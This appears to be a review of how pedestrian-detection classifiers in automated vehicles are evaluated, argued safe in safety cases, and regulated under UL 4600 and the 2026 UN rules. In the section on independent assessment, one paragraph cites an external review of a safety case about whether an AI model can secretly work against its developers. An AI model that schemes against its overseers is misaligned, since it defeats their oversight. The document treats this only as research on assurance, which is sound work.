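In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) retrained a system that learns detection and planning together, making it pay more attention to the near side of objects. Averaged over ten training runs, its benchmark score worsened even though it collided less often. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, while the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. This was an open-loop test on nuScenes recordings, so a collision means that a planned path overlapped with recorded traffic.

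The same paper shows how easily a correlation can turn into an unjustified prediction. Liao and colleagues estimate that sharing data from roadside sensors would cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. Their formula multiplies the improvement in the detection score by 0.8 × 2.34 ÷ 5, where 0.8 is an assumed correlation, 2.34 is the random variation in yearly collisions at one intersection, and 5 is the typical spread of detection scores. The random variation in collisions is unrelated to differences between detectors, so the result has no clear meaning. If the detection score improved twice as much, the formula would predict a negative number of collisions. Liao and colleagues say their analysis rests on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop and field studies.

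Scores for planning software have similar problems. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight systems on NAVSIM, where recorded traffic does not react to the vehicle, and Bench2Drive, where simulated traffic does. The overall NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive's closed-loop driving score, but the correlation was only 0.45 for NAVSIM's collision component, compared with 0.83 for its measure of progress along the route.

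The driving score rewards completing the route as well as avoiding collisions, so it does not measure safety alone. This result therefore does not show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress. SafeDrive, which had the best collision component, came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules they used. With only eight systems, the cause remains uncertain.

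Two other findings are reasons for caution about open-loop tests. *iPad* (2025) compares 20 saved versions of one driving system and finds that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop, possibly because the recorded traffic could not react. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) notes that systems with no perception at all can look competitive in open-loop tests on nuScenes, so a good score on those tests is not evidence that a vehicle can detect pedestrians.

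### From the cause of an error to a failure

Burton's causal model helps to explain why such measures disappoint. In the model, a cause such as missing training data produces an insufficiency, for example poor recognition of people in dark clothing. A triggering condition, such as an unlit street, turns the insufficiency into an error, here a missed pedestrian. The error becomes a failure if no other part of the system compensates for it. Burton distinguishes four categories of evidence, which address different steps:

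| Evidence | Example for pedestrians | Step it addresses | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Missed encounters in a test | The whole chain | Whether the test matches the road |
| Evaluation of the model's weaknesses | Misses by lighting, runs of misses, resistance to noise | Insufficiency to error | Whether these weaknesses cause the failures that matter |
| Measures during operation | Share of misses caught by a radar check | Error to failure | Whether the check also catches rare and unfamiliar cases |
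| Measures during design | Balanced training images | Cause to insufficiency | Whether the data include every relevant kind of person and scene |

Burton classes coverage as a measure of the network's internals and warns that such measures may not directly capture anything that leads to errors. Under the model, a researcher who proposes one has to show that it reveals an insufficiency, that the insufficiency causes errors on the road, and that the rest of the vehicle does not already catch those errors. The studies of neuron coverage found little support for even the first of these claims.

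*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes the remaining uncertainty on a four-level scale. The first two levels concern chance and can be expressed in numbers. For example, a test of 300,000 encounters without a miss gives an upper limit on the miss rate. The third level concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, such as whether the test included enough people in wheelchairs. At the fourth level, engineers do not know the structure of the problem well enough to say what is missing.

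More testing of the same kind reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. For pedestrian recognition, Burton and Herd place the incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian at the fourth level. They suggest restricting the environment, continuing to collect observations after release, and changing the task so that the vehicle detects all obstacles, human or not. Like Kläs and colleagues, they doubt that tests can establish how well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs.

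Burton proposes the causal model and illustrates it with a table of errors and countermeasures for pedestrian detection, but does not test it in an experiment. It is therefore still unclear whether teams that use the model build safer systems.

### Access to data, models and safety cases

Kim and colleagues could test NLC because its designers had published their code and results. Schreier and colleagues relied on an open simulator and open detector software, and anyone can check the argument in SMIRK's published safety case for errors. With such material, researchers can refute a method or show that it works in at least one setting, but they cannot find out how well it would work on a commercial vehicle, because companies keep most of their models, driving logs and safety cases private. Faults left in a product after a company's own tests are probably harder to find than those a researcher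 plants in a small network.

Joint projects can narrow this gap. In KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI"), carmakers, suppliers and research institutes worked together on pedestrian detection. The project ran from 2019 to 2022 with funding from Germany's economics ministry. Its members used synthetic images made for the project, which let them control a person's pose, clothing and surroundings and try many methods on the same data. Burton and researchers from member companies also developed a method for building the safety argument. Burton and Herd say it focuses on how to choose evidence and how to show that a countermeasure has worked.

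The project could not settle whether a method that finds faults in synthetic images finds the same faults on real roads. It also had no fleet in service, so researchers could not compare failures in use with the earlier test results. In 2023, after the project had ended, Burton and Herd wrote that the industry still had not agreed on which methods were sufficient to evaluate a learned component in a safety-critical system.

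Companies have understandable reasons for secrecy. Driving data are expensive to collect and label, and competitors could use them. The recordings show faces and number plates, so privacy law restricts sharing. Someone with the network's weights can calculate image changes that make it fail. A safety case lists known weaknesses, which lawyers could quote after a crash. Even SMIRK's partners worried about liability.

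Most of these reasons apply less to counts of missed pedestrians by lighting, distance and software version than to raw images and weights, although the worry about liability remains. A company could also let outside researchers run a method on its computers and publish the results without taking the data away. Researchers could then check whether a score calculated before release predicted the miss rate in service, which they cannot learn from a simulator.

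## How is the evidence joined into a safety case that outsiders can check?

Outsiders can rarely test a commercial vehicle's classifier, so they depend on the developer's safety case, which explains why the tests, data checks and monitors make the vehicle safe enough. Kelly (2003), a safety engineer at the University of York, describes how European regulators moved away from prescriptive codes and made developers and operators responsible for arguing that their systems are acceptably safe. Developers must therefore give reasons as well as results, and other people can check both.

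### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the test labels are correct". Evidence is a record of something people observed or measured, such as a test report. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of more detailed claims, justifies a claim. Engineers usually draw the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

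This scheme is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has much the same structure but calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions". The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the notation, which also has symbols for context and assumptions. AMLAS uses GSN for its argument patterns.

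Bloomfield and colleagues build their templates from five standard types of argument step, drawn from an analysis of real safety cases. Each step has a side claim, which is a condition that must hold for the step to work.

### A small case for braking

The following invented case uses all five types. It assumes the vehicle may fail to brake in time in two of every 100,000 encounters. The pedestrian budget covers one of these failures, and faults in planning or the brakes account for the other.

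| Claim or evidence | How it supports the claim above | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| C1. The vehicle brakes for pedestrians within its ODD | | |
| C2. On city streets at up to 50 km/h, the vehicle fails to brake in time in at most two of 100,000 encounters | Concretion: C2 gives C1 a measurable meaning | The limit follows from the hazard analysis |
| C3. Perception misses the pedestrian in at most one of 100,000 encounters; C4. Planning or the brakes fail in at most one of 100,000 | Decomposition: together, the two rates are at most two in 100,000 | The vehicle has no other way of failing to brake |
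| C5. In encounters like those in the test, perception misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000, with 95% confidence | Substitution: the test stands in for the road | The test matches the operational profile, and the tested software is the released version |
| C6. Perception recognised the pedestrian in 300,000 successive encounters, and no other misses occurred | Calculation: the 3/n rule gives the limit in C5 | Encounters are independent, and testers fixed the length of the test in advance |
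| E1. Test report | Evidence incorporation: the report establishes C6 | The labels are correct, and testers recorded every miss |

Some of these steps are much stronger than others. The step from C3 and C4 to C2 is addition, and it holds even if the two kinds of failure are related. The step from C5 to C3 depends on a judgement that the test resembles the road. The wording also becomes more confident towards the top. C5 includes the 95%, but C1 states without qualification that the vehicle brakes. C4 has no evidence yet. Until the developer adds a branch with code reviews and brake tests, the case does not establish C1, however good the classifier is.

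### How a reviewer attacks it

A reviewer can accept the test report as accurate and still reject the safety case. If the test included far fewer night encounters than the vehicle will have in service, as in the earlier example, a classifier that is weak at night could pass the test but exceed the budget on the road. The side claim between C5 and C3 is then false. The developer can test more at night, or restrict the ODD to daylight and narrow C1 to match.

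The reviewer can also ask whether C2 follows from the hazard. If testers count only encounters in which the vehicle could still have stopped, they leave out collisions with people who step out from between parked cars just ahead. C2 can then be true of a vehicle that regularly hits people. C1 also leaves out unnecessary braking, so a vehicle that braked all the time would satisfy it.

A blind spot shared by the classifier and its monitor is harder to detect. Suppose the developer cannot test 300,000 encounters and argues that the classifier misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor catches 99% of these misses, so the vehicle misses only one pedestrian in 100,000. The 99% figure comes from tests with artificial fog. If both components learned from images with few people in dark clothes, the monitor may catch only half of the real misses. The vehicle then misses one pedestrian in 2,000,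 which is 50 times the allowed rate.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise developers not to assume that failures are independent, and to use experimental data on their correlation where possible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says developers should check that evidence holds under the same conditions before pooling it. For example, testing a classifier in rain and a monitor in sunshine does not give their combined miss rate in either weather.

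### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Each of these objections is a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim or an inference. The missing night tests are an undercutting defeater because they weaken the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as ten missed pedestrians in the first 100,000 encounters after release.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) made the search for defeaters a formal part of the safety case. The developer records each defeater and how it was resolved, much as safety engineers log hazards. The developer can show that the doubt is unfounded, or remove it by changing the vehicle or the case. Otherwise it remains as a residual doubt, and whoever approves deployment must knowingly accept the remaining risk (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025).

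Under Assurance 2.0, developers should also make every reasoning step deductive, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower claims and the side claim are true. This is often impossible early in a project, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim that means "something missing here" and leaving it without evidence as a reminder of the gap.

They show how this exposes careless wording, such as a report that a system "passed N tests". That report proves little, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way do not count. The claim has to be that the system passed N tests in a row and that no other failures occurred, which is why C6 mentions other misses.

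Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe is:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability if the claim is false. Suppose a good classifier misses one pedestrian in a million and a bad one misses one in 50,000. The good one has a 99% chance of completing 10,000 encounters without a miss, and the bad one has an 82% chance, so completing that test without a miss has a weight of only 0.09. Over 300,000 encounters, the chances fall to 74% and 0.25%, and the weight rises to 0.99. If the doubt concerns pedestrians at night and all the tests took place by day, both classifiers may be equally likely to pass, in which case the weight is zero.

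Developers can also have a separate team write a countercase arguing that the vehicle does not brake reliably. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

A long list of resolved defeaters can mislead, because a developer can add trivial doubts and then dismiss them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for raising or dismissing each defeater, the assumptions behind that judgement, and how badly the defeater could damage the argument. A reviewer can then check whether the developer dismissed a serious doubt too easily.

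### How confident is the developer?

An Assurance 2.0 assessment covers how well the evidence and reasoning support the claim, whether the developer has resolved the known defeaters, and which doubts remain. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

They do allow calculations in simple situations. If every step is deductive and the supporting claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each supporting claim. The braking case depends on C4 and five side claims. An assessor who is 95% sure of each would be only 74% sure of C1, before counting the statistical uncertainty in the test. If the claims are not independent, the figure could be as low as 70%, because six doubts of 5% can add up to 30%.

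Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer ratings such as low, medium and high. They cite Graydon and Holloway's study of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments, which found that all 12 could produce implausible results. A precise percentage for the whole case should therefore not reassure a regulator unless the developer can justify every number behind it.

*R-BED* (2026) instead gives each claim one of four statuses: supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. For a claim about a rate, the developer must fix the acceptable limit before the test. If one miss had occurred in the 300,000 encounters, the 95% upper limit would be about one in 63,000. C5 would then be unresolved. That status gives no reason to treat the vehicle as safe, but it does not prove that the vehicle is unsafe.

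### Assurance 2.0 applied to a self-driving system

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, applied Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, a driving system from the British company Wayve. One team member works at Wayve and the rest work at the University of Warwick. They wanted a structure to cover every relevant safety argument.

The team divided the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into three phases: requirements, testing, and operation after release. Together, these phases have 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. Each stage has five subcases, covering people, tools, methods, materials (including data and documents) and the organisation, and five more for how well each of these has been checked. This makes 150 subcases before any defeaters are added, so the team prepared spreadsheets and hopes that software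 will later draw the diagrams from them.

The paper presents three parts of the case. The first covers the people who test the system, and its evidence is their CVs and reports on whether they are suitably qualified and experienced. The second covers the monitoring methods and uses written descriptions and audit reports. The third covers the requirements and uses mainly documents and reviews, plus a report that scores the quality of the data set.

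The published tables contain no failure rates and no defeaters. A reviewer could learn from them what qualifications the test manager needs, but not how often the vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian. The example shows how to organise a large project's records, but not that Assurance 2.0 finds faults in a vehicle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence. Their claim to completeness is also doubtful, because a full list of development stages can still leave out a hazard nobody thought of.

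### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes the safety case the central document throughout a vehicle's life. It requires a structured argument supported by evidence, as well as safety performance indicators. It also lists many topics for the developer to consider.

UL 4600 does not set a maximum miss rate for pedestrian detection. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a standard that sets high-level objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them. Two developers could therefore follow UL 4600 with different limits, so a reviewer has to examine how each developer justifies its limit.

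UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment of the case. The assessor need not come from another company but must be independent of the team that developed the vehicle. *R-BED* distinguishes levels of independence. At the lowest level, the team that builds or operates the system also assesses it. At a higher level, a separate department with its own reporting line assesses it. *R-BED* stresses that independence does not make evidence correct, since an independent assessor can overlook the same gap as the developer.

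### Assessing a case from the bottom up

An assessor who starts from the top claim may approve a sensible argument without noticing that nobody carried out the work it describes. Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, a paper by a team at Waymo, therefore start from the individual claims and evidence. They rate the support for each claim in two domains:

- Procedural support: has the company formally specified a process for achieving what it claims?
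- Implementation support: does the evidence show that people followed that process?

For example, the side claim that the test labels are correct would have procedural support if a written rule required a second person to check a sample of images. It would have implementation support if there were records of that check for this test. With the rule but no records, the claim would be only partly supported.

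Schnelle and colleagues assess the status of each piece of evidence separately from the claims. This is useful because a claim may have a good process behind it while a particular report is still a draft or describes an older version of the software. They provide scoring tables for both assessments and consider claims individually and together.

A claim could still score well in both domains and be false. For example, two people may follow the labelling rule exactly and overlook the same dim figure. Even if every individual claim scores well, the claims together may not justify the top claim. Schnelle and colleagues describe the method as inconclusive on its own and intend it mainly for internal decisions about improvements. Waymo's wider approach combines the method with a top-down assessment of the argument.

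Outside assessments can have similar limits. EVMagz reported that the German testing company TÜV SÜD spent several months in 2025 reviewing Waymo's safety case programme, including its policies and how staff applied them. According to Waymo, quoted in CleanTechnica (2025), the auditors interviewed team members and found that the programme met an industry best-practice guide and the assurance standard ISO 15026-2. This is evidence that Waymo maintains its safety case properly, but the public cannot learn from it what miss rate Waymo claims for pedestrians or whether the tests support that claim.

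*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a closer check of the reasoning in a safety case about whether an AI model can secretly work against its developers. Two reviewers took separate branches of the argument, examined the logic of every element and then criticised each other's work. They recorded their objections in the argument as defeaters. They found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing side claims and unresolved defeaters. The same procedure would suit the braking case, where most of the doubts are in the side claims.

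### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a prominent critic of safety cases, objects that they are prone to confirmation bias (cited in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, 2018). People who set out to show that a vehicle is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

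The Nimrod disaster is the standard example of a safety case that failed. In 2006 the British patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes the official review's finding that drawing up the aircraft's safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". The review also found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people without giving them good reason to be reassured.

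Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. They accept that confirmation bias is a real risk. When asked whether safety cases work, they answer that the same question remains open for most other safety activities. That is a fair reply to critics who would replace safety cases with another untested method, but it doesn't show that safety cases work.

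*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a case produced only to satisfy a documentation requirement has little value and is likely to become "shelf-ware", and that better practice does not require new notations or tools. Bloomfield and Rushby use defeaters and countercases to reduce bias at every step, because outside reviews usually come late and infrequently.

The best available evidence on defeaters comes from interviews. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, spoke to 19 people who had worked on real cases:

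| Practice or opinion | Participants out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Had used peer or independent review | 19 |
| Had used defeaters | 12 |
| Had used checklists, including ones based on UL 4600 | 9 |
| Had used numerical confidence methods on a real system | 2 |
| Had a negative opinion of numerical methods | 13 |
| Had used confidence assessments to support a deployment decision | 6 |

One participant's company had written a safety case for each release of its product. When the team first searched systematically for doubts, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about 12 of which were difficult to fix. This supports the view that ordinary safety cases overlook objections and that searching for them systematically helps. But the account is one person's recollection, with no comparison team, and it does not show that the problems would have caused accidents.

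Participants also said that the search for defeaters has no clear end point, and some worried that leaving resolved doubts in the case would attract unfair criticism. Thirteen of the 19 participants named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence. One numerical method needs at least three numbers for every element of the argument, so a case with 500 elements would need at least 1,500. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the industry as a whole.

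None of this shows whether safety cases prevent accidents. *Ethical Assurance* cites Sujan and Habli's explanation that industries develop safety cases so differently that researchers cannot easily separate a case's effect from that of the surrounding culture. Researchers could run a smaller experiment by planting known flaws in several braking cases, giving some reviewers the full argument and others only the test reports, and counting how many flaws each group finds.

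### One case for three groups

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a shared document that organisations use for different purposes. It proposes one tool to help developers build a safety case, another to help government bodies or accredited assessors check it, and a registry to preserve approved versions.

In the braking case, a developer would first notice that C4 has no evidence. The developer would then know to look for a different kind of evidence, because more classifier tests would not fill that gap. When a reviewer objects to the share of night encounters, the developer can trace which claims depend on it.

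Researchers would look for inferences that nobody has tested. The addition in C2 needs no experiment, but the step from C5 to C3 holds only if test performance predicts performance on the road. A researcher could test this assumption by comparing several vehicles' miss rates before and after release. If the prediction regularly failed at night, every safety case that relied on the same step would need revision.

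A regulator needs to know who made each claim, for which software version, and on what evidence. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a table that lists each test case's result and whether the vehicle passed. This is enough for specific requirements, but a general one, such as avoiding all reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, also needs an argument that the tests cover the relevant situations. If the vehicle later hits a pedestrian at night, the regulator can use these records to find who accepted the claim that the test matched real road conditions, and ask that person for the supporting data.

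## What does a regulator need to see, and what do the rules ask for?

An approval authority can check a new braking system by measuring its stopping distance and comparing it with a legal limit, but it has no such routine for a pedestrian classifier. In March 2025 Britain and Germany raised this problem at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules. In their proposal, archived as GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), they wrote that manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but that approval authorities and their technical services, the testing organisations that work for them, "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes".

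To make its decision, an authority needs to know how the manufacturer derived the tolerated miss rate, whether the tests support that rate for each group of pedestrians, which software version the testers used, and how the manufacturer will notice if the actual rate rises. It does not need the classifier's weights. The authority also needs people who can judge the manufacturer's answers. If a manufacturer reports 300,000 encounters without a miss, for example, someone at the authority has to think to ask how many different pedestrians those encounters included.

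### Approval before sale or enforcement afterwards

How much evidence an authority can ask for depends on when it decides. Under type approval, the manufacturer cannot sell the vehicle until the authority is satisfied. If the safety case contains too few night tests, the authority can withhold approval until the manufacturer has done more. Because the authority decides before the vehicle is sold, it needs evidence that predicts how the vehicle will behave.

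Under self-certification, the US regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts once vehicles are on the road. It needs crash and fault data that reveal defects early, and standards precise enough for it to show that a manufacturer has broken them. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, explains that US law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. A safety case fits this system badly because it ends in a judgement, and two competent assessors may disagree about, for example, whether a vehicle was tested enough at night.

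In December 2024, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) asked 2,130 American adults about a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. Of those surveyed, 59% strongly supported the idea and another 20% somewhat supported it.

A track test with dummies would be useful for rejecting bad systems. If a regulator staged 100 encounters, a vehicle that missed one pedestrian in ten would almost certainly fail. But a vehicle that missed one in 1,000, a miss rate 100 times the illustrative pedestrian budget, would pass about 90% of the time. A manufacturer could also tune its classifier to the dummies if it knew the test in advance. The regulator would have to vary the test and would still need other evidence about rare misses.

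### The two UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the forum approved two rules for automated driving systems, and the rules' technical requirements closely match. Both cover Level 3 systems, which may ask a driver to take over, and systems with higher levels of automation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, explains how the two rules differ in legal effect.

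UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among type-approval jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply such a regulation recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's decision can give access to many markets. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. The GTR is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

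Under both rules, the manufacturer has to provide several kinds of evidence:

- **Safety management.** The manufacturer must have a system for managing safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life, with periodic internal and external audits.
- **Safety case.** It must show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- **Tests.** The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible.
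- **Monitoring in service.** The manufacturer must watch how the ADS performs after release and report safety-relevant events. It must report the most critical ones promptly and broader trends periodically.
- **Recorded data.** The vehicle must store data that allow investigators to analyse what the ADS did.

The authority reviews the safety case and may ask for demonstrations or more tests. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the co-chair of the group that drafted them, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

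Requiring a safety case suits learned components in one respect, because a manufacturer can tune a component to a fixed test but has to explain in a safety case why its evidence applies to the road. This flexibility makes the authority's work much harder, because it has to judge an argument instead of reading a measurement.

### Is Regulation No. 185 already law?

As of early December 2026, No. 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object by 30 January 2027, they will have adopted the regulation, and it will enter into force that day. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date, will not be bound by it on that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate,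 reporting after the June vote that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month.

Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, established GTR No. 26 at the UN by consensus on 24 June, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This does not place any obligation on manufacturers. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the text, and must notify the UN forum if it concludes that it cannot.

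### What counts as enough testing?

The clauses on test coverage come closest to the question of whether a classifier has been tested on the right pedestrians. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a page by a company that sells software for measuring coverage, quotes or paraphrases the main ones. The paragraph numbers below are those of No. 185:

| Paragraph | Content |
|---|---|
| 7.3.2.13 | The manufacturer describes how it identifies and generates normal, critical and failure scenarios |
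| 7.3.2.14 | It explains how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions |
| 7.3.2.16(a) | It states the method, measures and targets it used to decide that coverage of the ODD is reasonable |
| 8.3.1.4(g) | The tests must reasonably cover foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the edges of the ODD |
| 8.3.2.1.2 | The assessor checks that simulation, track and road tests together give enough coverage |
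| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | The assessor checks the tests for coverage, consistency and relevance |

The manufacturer sets the coverage target, and the assessor decides whether it is reasonable. Suppose the manufacturer sets a target of 95% for the earlier table of 108 combinations of lighting, pose, occlusion and distance. It can meet this target by testing 103 of them, and the five it leaves out could all involve partly hidden pedestrians at night.

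Covering a combination also gives little information about its miss rate. If the vehicle recognises the pedestrian in ten tests out of ten, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is still 26%. Reducing that limit to one in 1,000 for every combination would take about 3,000 tests each, or 324,000 in total. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of independent tests and misses in each combination, as well as the percentage of combinations covered.

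Foretellix's claim that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation goes further than the clauses it quotes. Road testing is one of the three required sources of evidence. Miles without a breakdown by conditions are weak evidence, as is a coverage percentage without miss rates. Foretellix also has a commercial interest in making coverage sound decisive.

### How little the rules contain about a classifier

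The UN requirements describe the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Sidley quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Another rule requires the ADS to detect and respond to relevant objects and events. But the text sets no numerical performance limits, such as a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. As with UL 4600, two manufacturers could justify different limits, and the authority would have to decide whether either was acceptable.

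According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an annex to the draft lists ways that pedestrians, cyclists and animals behave. An assessor can use such a list to check whether the tests include, for example, people crossing outside a crosswalk, which Uber's software did not account for in Tempe. The list does not show whether the training images included people in wheelchairs or whether the test labels were correct.

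The drafters also found it difficult to specify what a vehicle must recognise. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. Developers face the same problem when they decide which objects labellers should mark.

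The rules' main requirements are technology-neutral, and an authority that wants to examine a classifier's data or training has to do so through the safety case and the audit of the manufacturer's processes. The draft GTR does contain a statement about AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a paper clarifying it, which CLEPA and OICA, the groups representing car-parts suppliers and carmakers, submitted in December 2025.

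Regulators have good reason to set requirements for the whole vehicle. A limit on the classifier alone would not have addressed most of what went wrong in Tempe, and it would become obsolete when designs changed. A manufacturer with a separate radar-based emergency brake can also tolerate a weaker camera classifier. But the classifier's rare misses will not show up in assessors' own tests, so assessors also have to look for them in the manufacturer's results for the component.

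### A careful driver as the benchmark

Both rules compare the ADS with a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports considers this a sound general concept but insufficient without objective criteria, because manufacturers need to know what they are certifying and NHTSA needs to know what to check.

Whether a self-driving car counts as safer than a human driver can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Waymo compares its cars with average drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that careful drivers have half the average rate of injury crashes. Waymo's 82% reduction would then become 64%. With the lower San Francisco benchmark that the insurance researchers used, Waymo's cars have 47% fewer injury crashes than average drivers but would have slightly more than careful ones. An authority therefore has to choose a benchmark before it sees the results, or the manufacturer can pick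 the one that makes its vehicle look safest.

Crash rates are also unavailable for a new system, so the authority has to accept a comparison in test scenarios. It might ask, for example, whether an attentive driver could have avoided hitting a pedestrian who stepped out two seconds ahead. This comparison works less well for recognition than for reactions, because a careful driver almost never mistakes a person in a carnival costume for part of the background, and nobody has measured how often such mistakes happen.

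### Can authorities check what they receive?

The rules give authorities more to examine, but some authorities still lack the expertise to examine it. At the forum in March 2026, Sweden's representative repeated that the way authorities and technical services should assess the use of AI would eventually need to be clarified. A report on virtual testing in UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the qualifications of authorities and technical services among the unresolved issues. An assessor who doesn't know how a simulator models reflections from wet clothing, for example, cannot tell whether a billion simulated encounters are good evidence of safety.

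Mutual recognition makes this more serious. When Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval, Britain's representative said it would apply only to those that grant approvals. A country that imports a vehicle therefore depends on how well the granting authority understood the safety case. If that authority overlooks a weakness in how the vehicle performs at night, pedestrians in every participating country are at risk.

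The text of No. 185 also has gaps that make assessment harder. In a September 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain identified requirements with no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions with no matching requirement. Where instructions are missing, two authorities may check the same requirement differently or not at all. Where the requirement is missing, a manufacturer can object that it has no obligation to provide what the assessor wants.

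The forum's working party on automated vehicles prepared a guidance document to reduce such differences and submitted it in November 2026. It covers safety case structure, test environments and ways of providing evidence, among other subjects, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A new workshop on putting the rules into practice first met in October. Authorities will be learning to apply the rules while they are still changing, because the drafting group has a mandate for another three years and expects to propose at least two rounds of amendments, according to a request summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

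Ownership of the evidence is another practical difficulty, because a supplier, not the carmaker, often develops the perception software. Britain has raised the possibility of approving an ADS as a separate technical unit, as authorities approve lamps or tyres independently of the car. An authority could then examine the supplier's data and tests once instead of for every vehicle type. But Britain also warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A classifier that works behind one windscreen can also fail behind another, so the evidence would still need to include tests in each vehicle.

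### What should companies report from the road?

Authorities that cannot fully judge a safety case before a system enters service depend more on reports of how the system performs in use. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators that could support such reports. The research tested two indicators, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance indicator ranked the crash as riskier about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883), and time to collision did so about 83% of the time (0.832).

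These results are encouraging for indicators that need no access to the neural network. But the data come from human drivers, whose mistakes differ from those of an ADS. The indicators also miss any pedestrian that the vehicle doesn't detect and therefore doesn't log.

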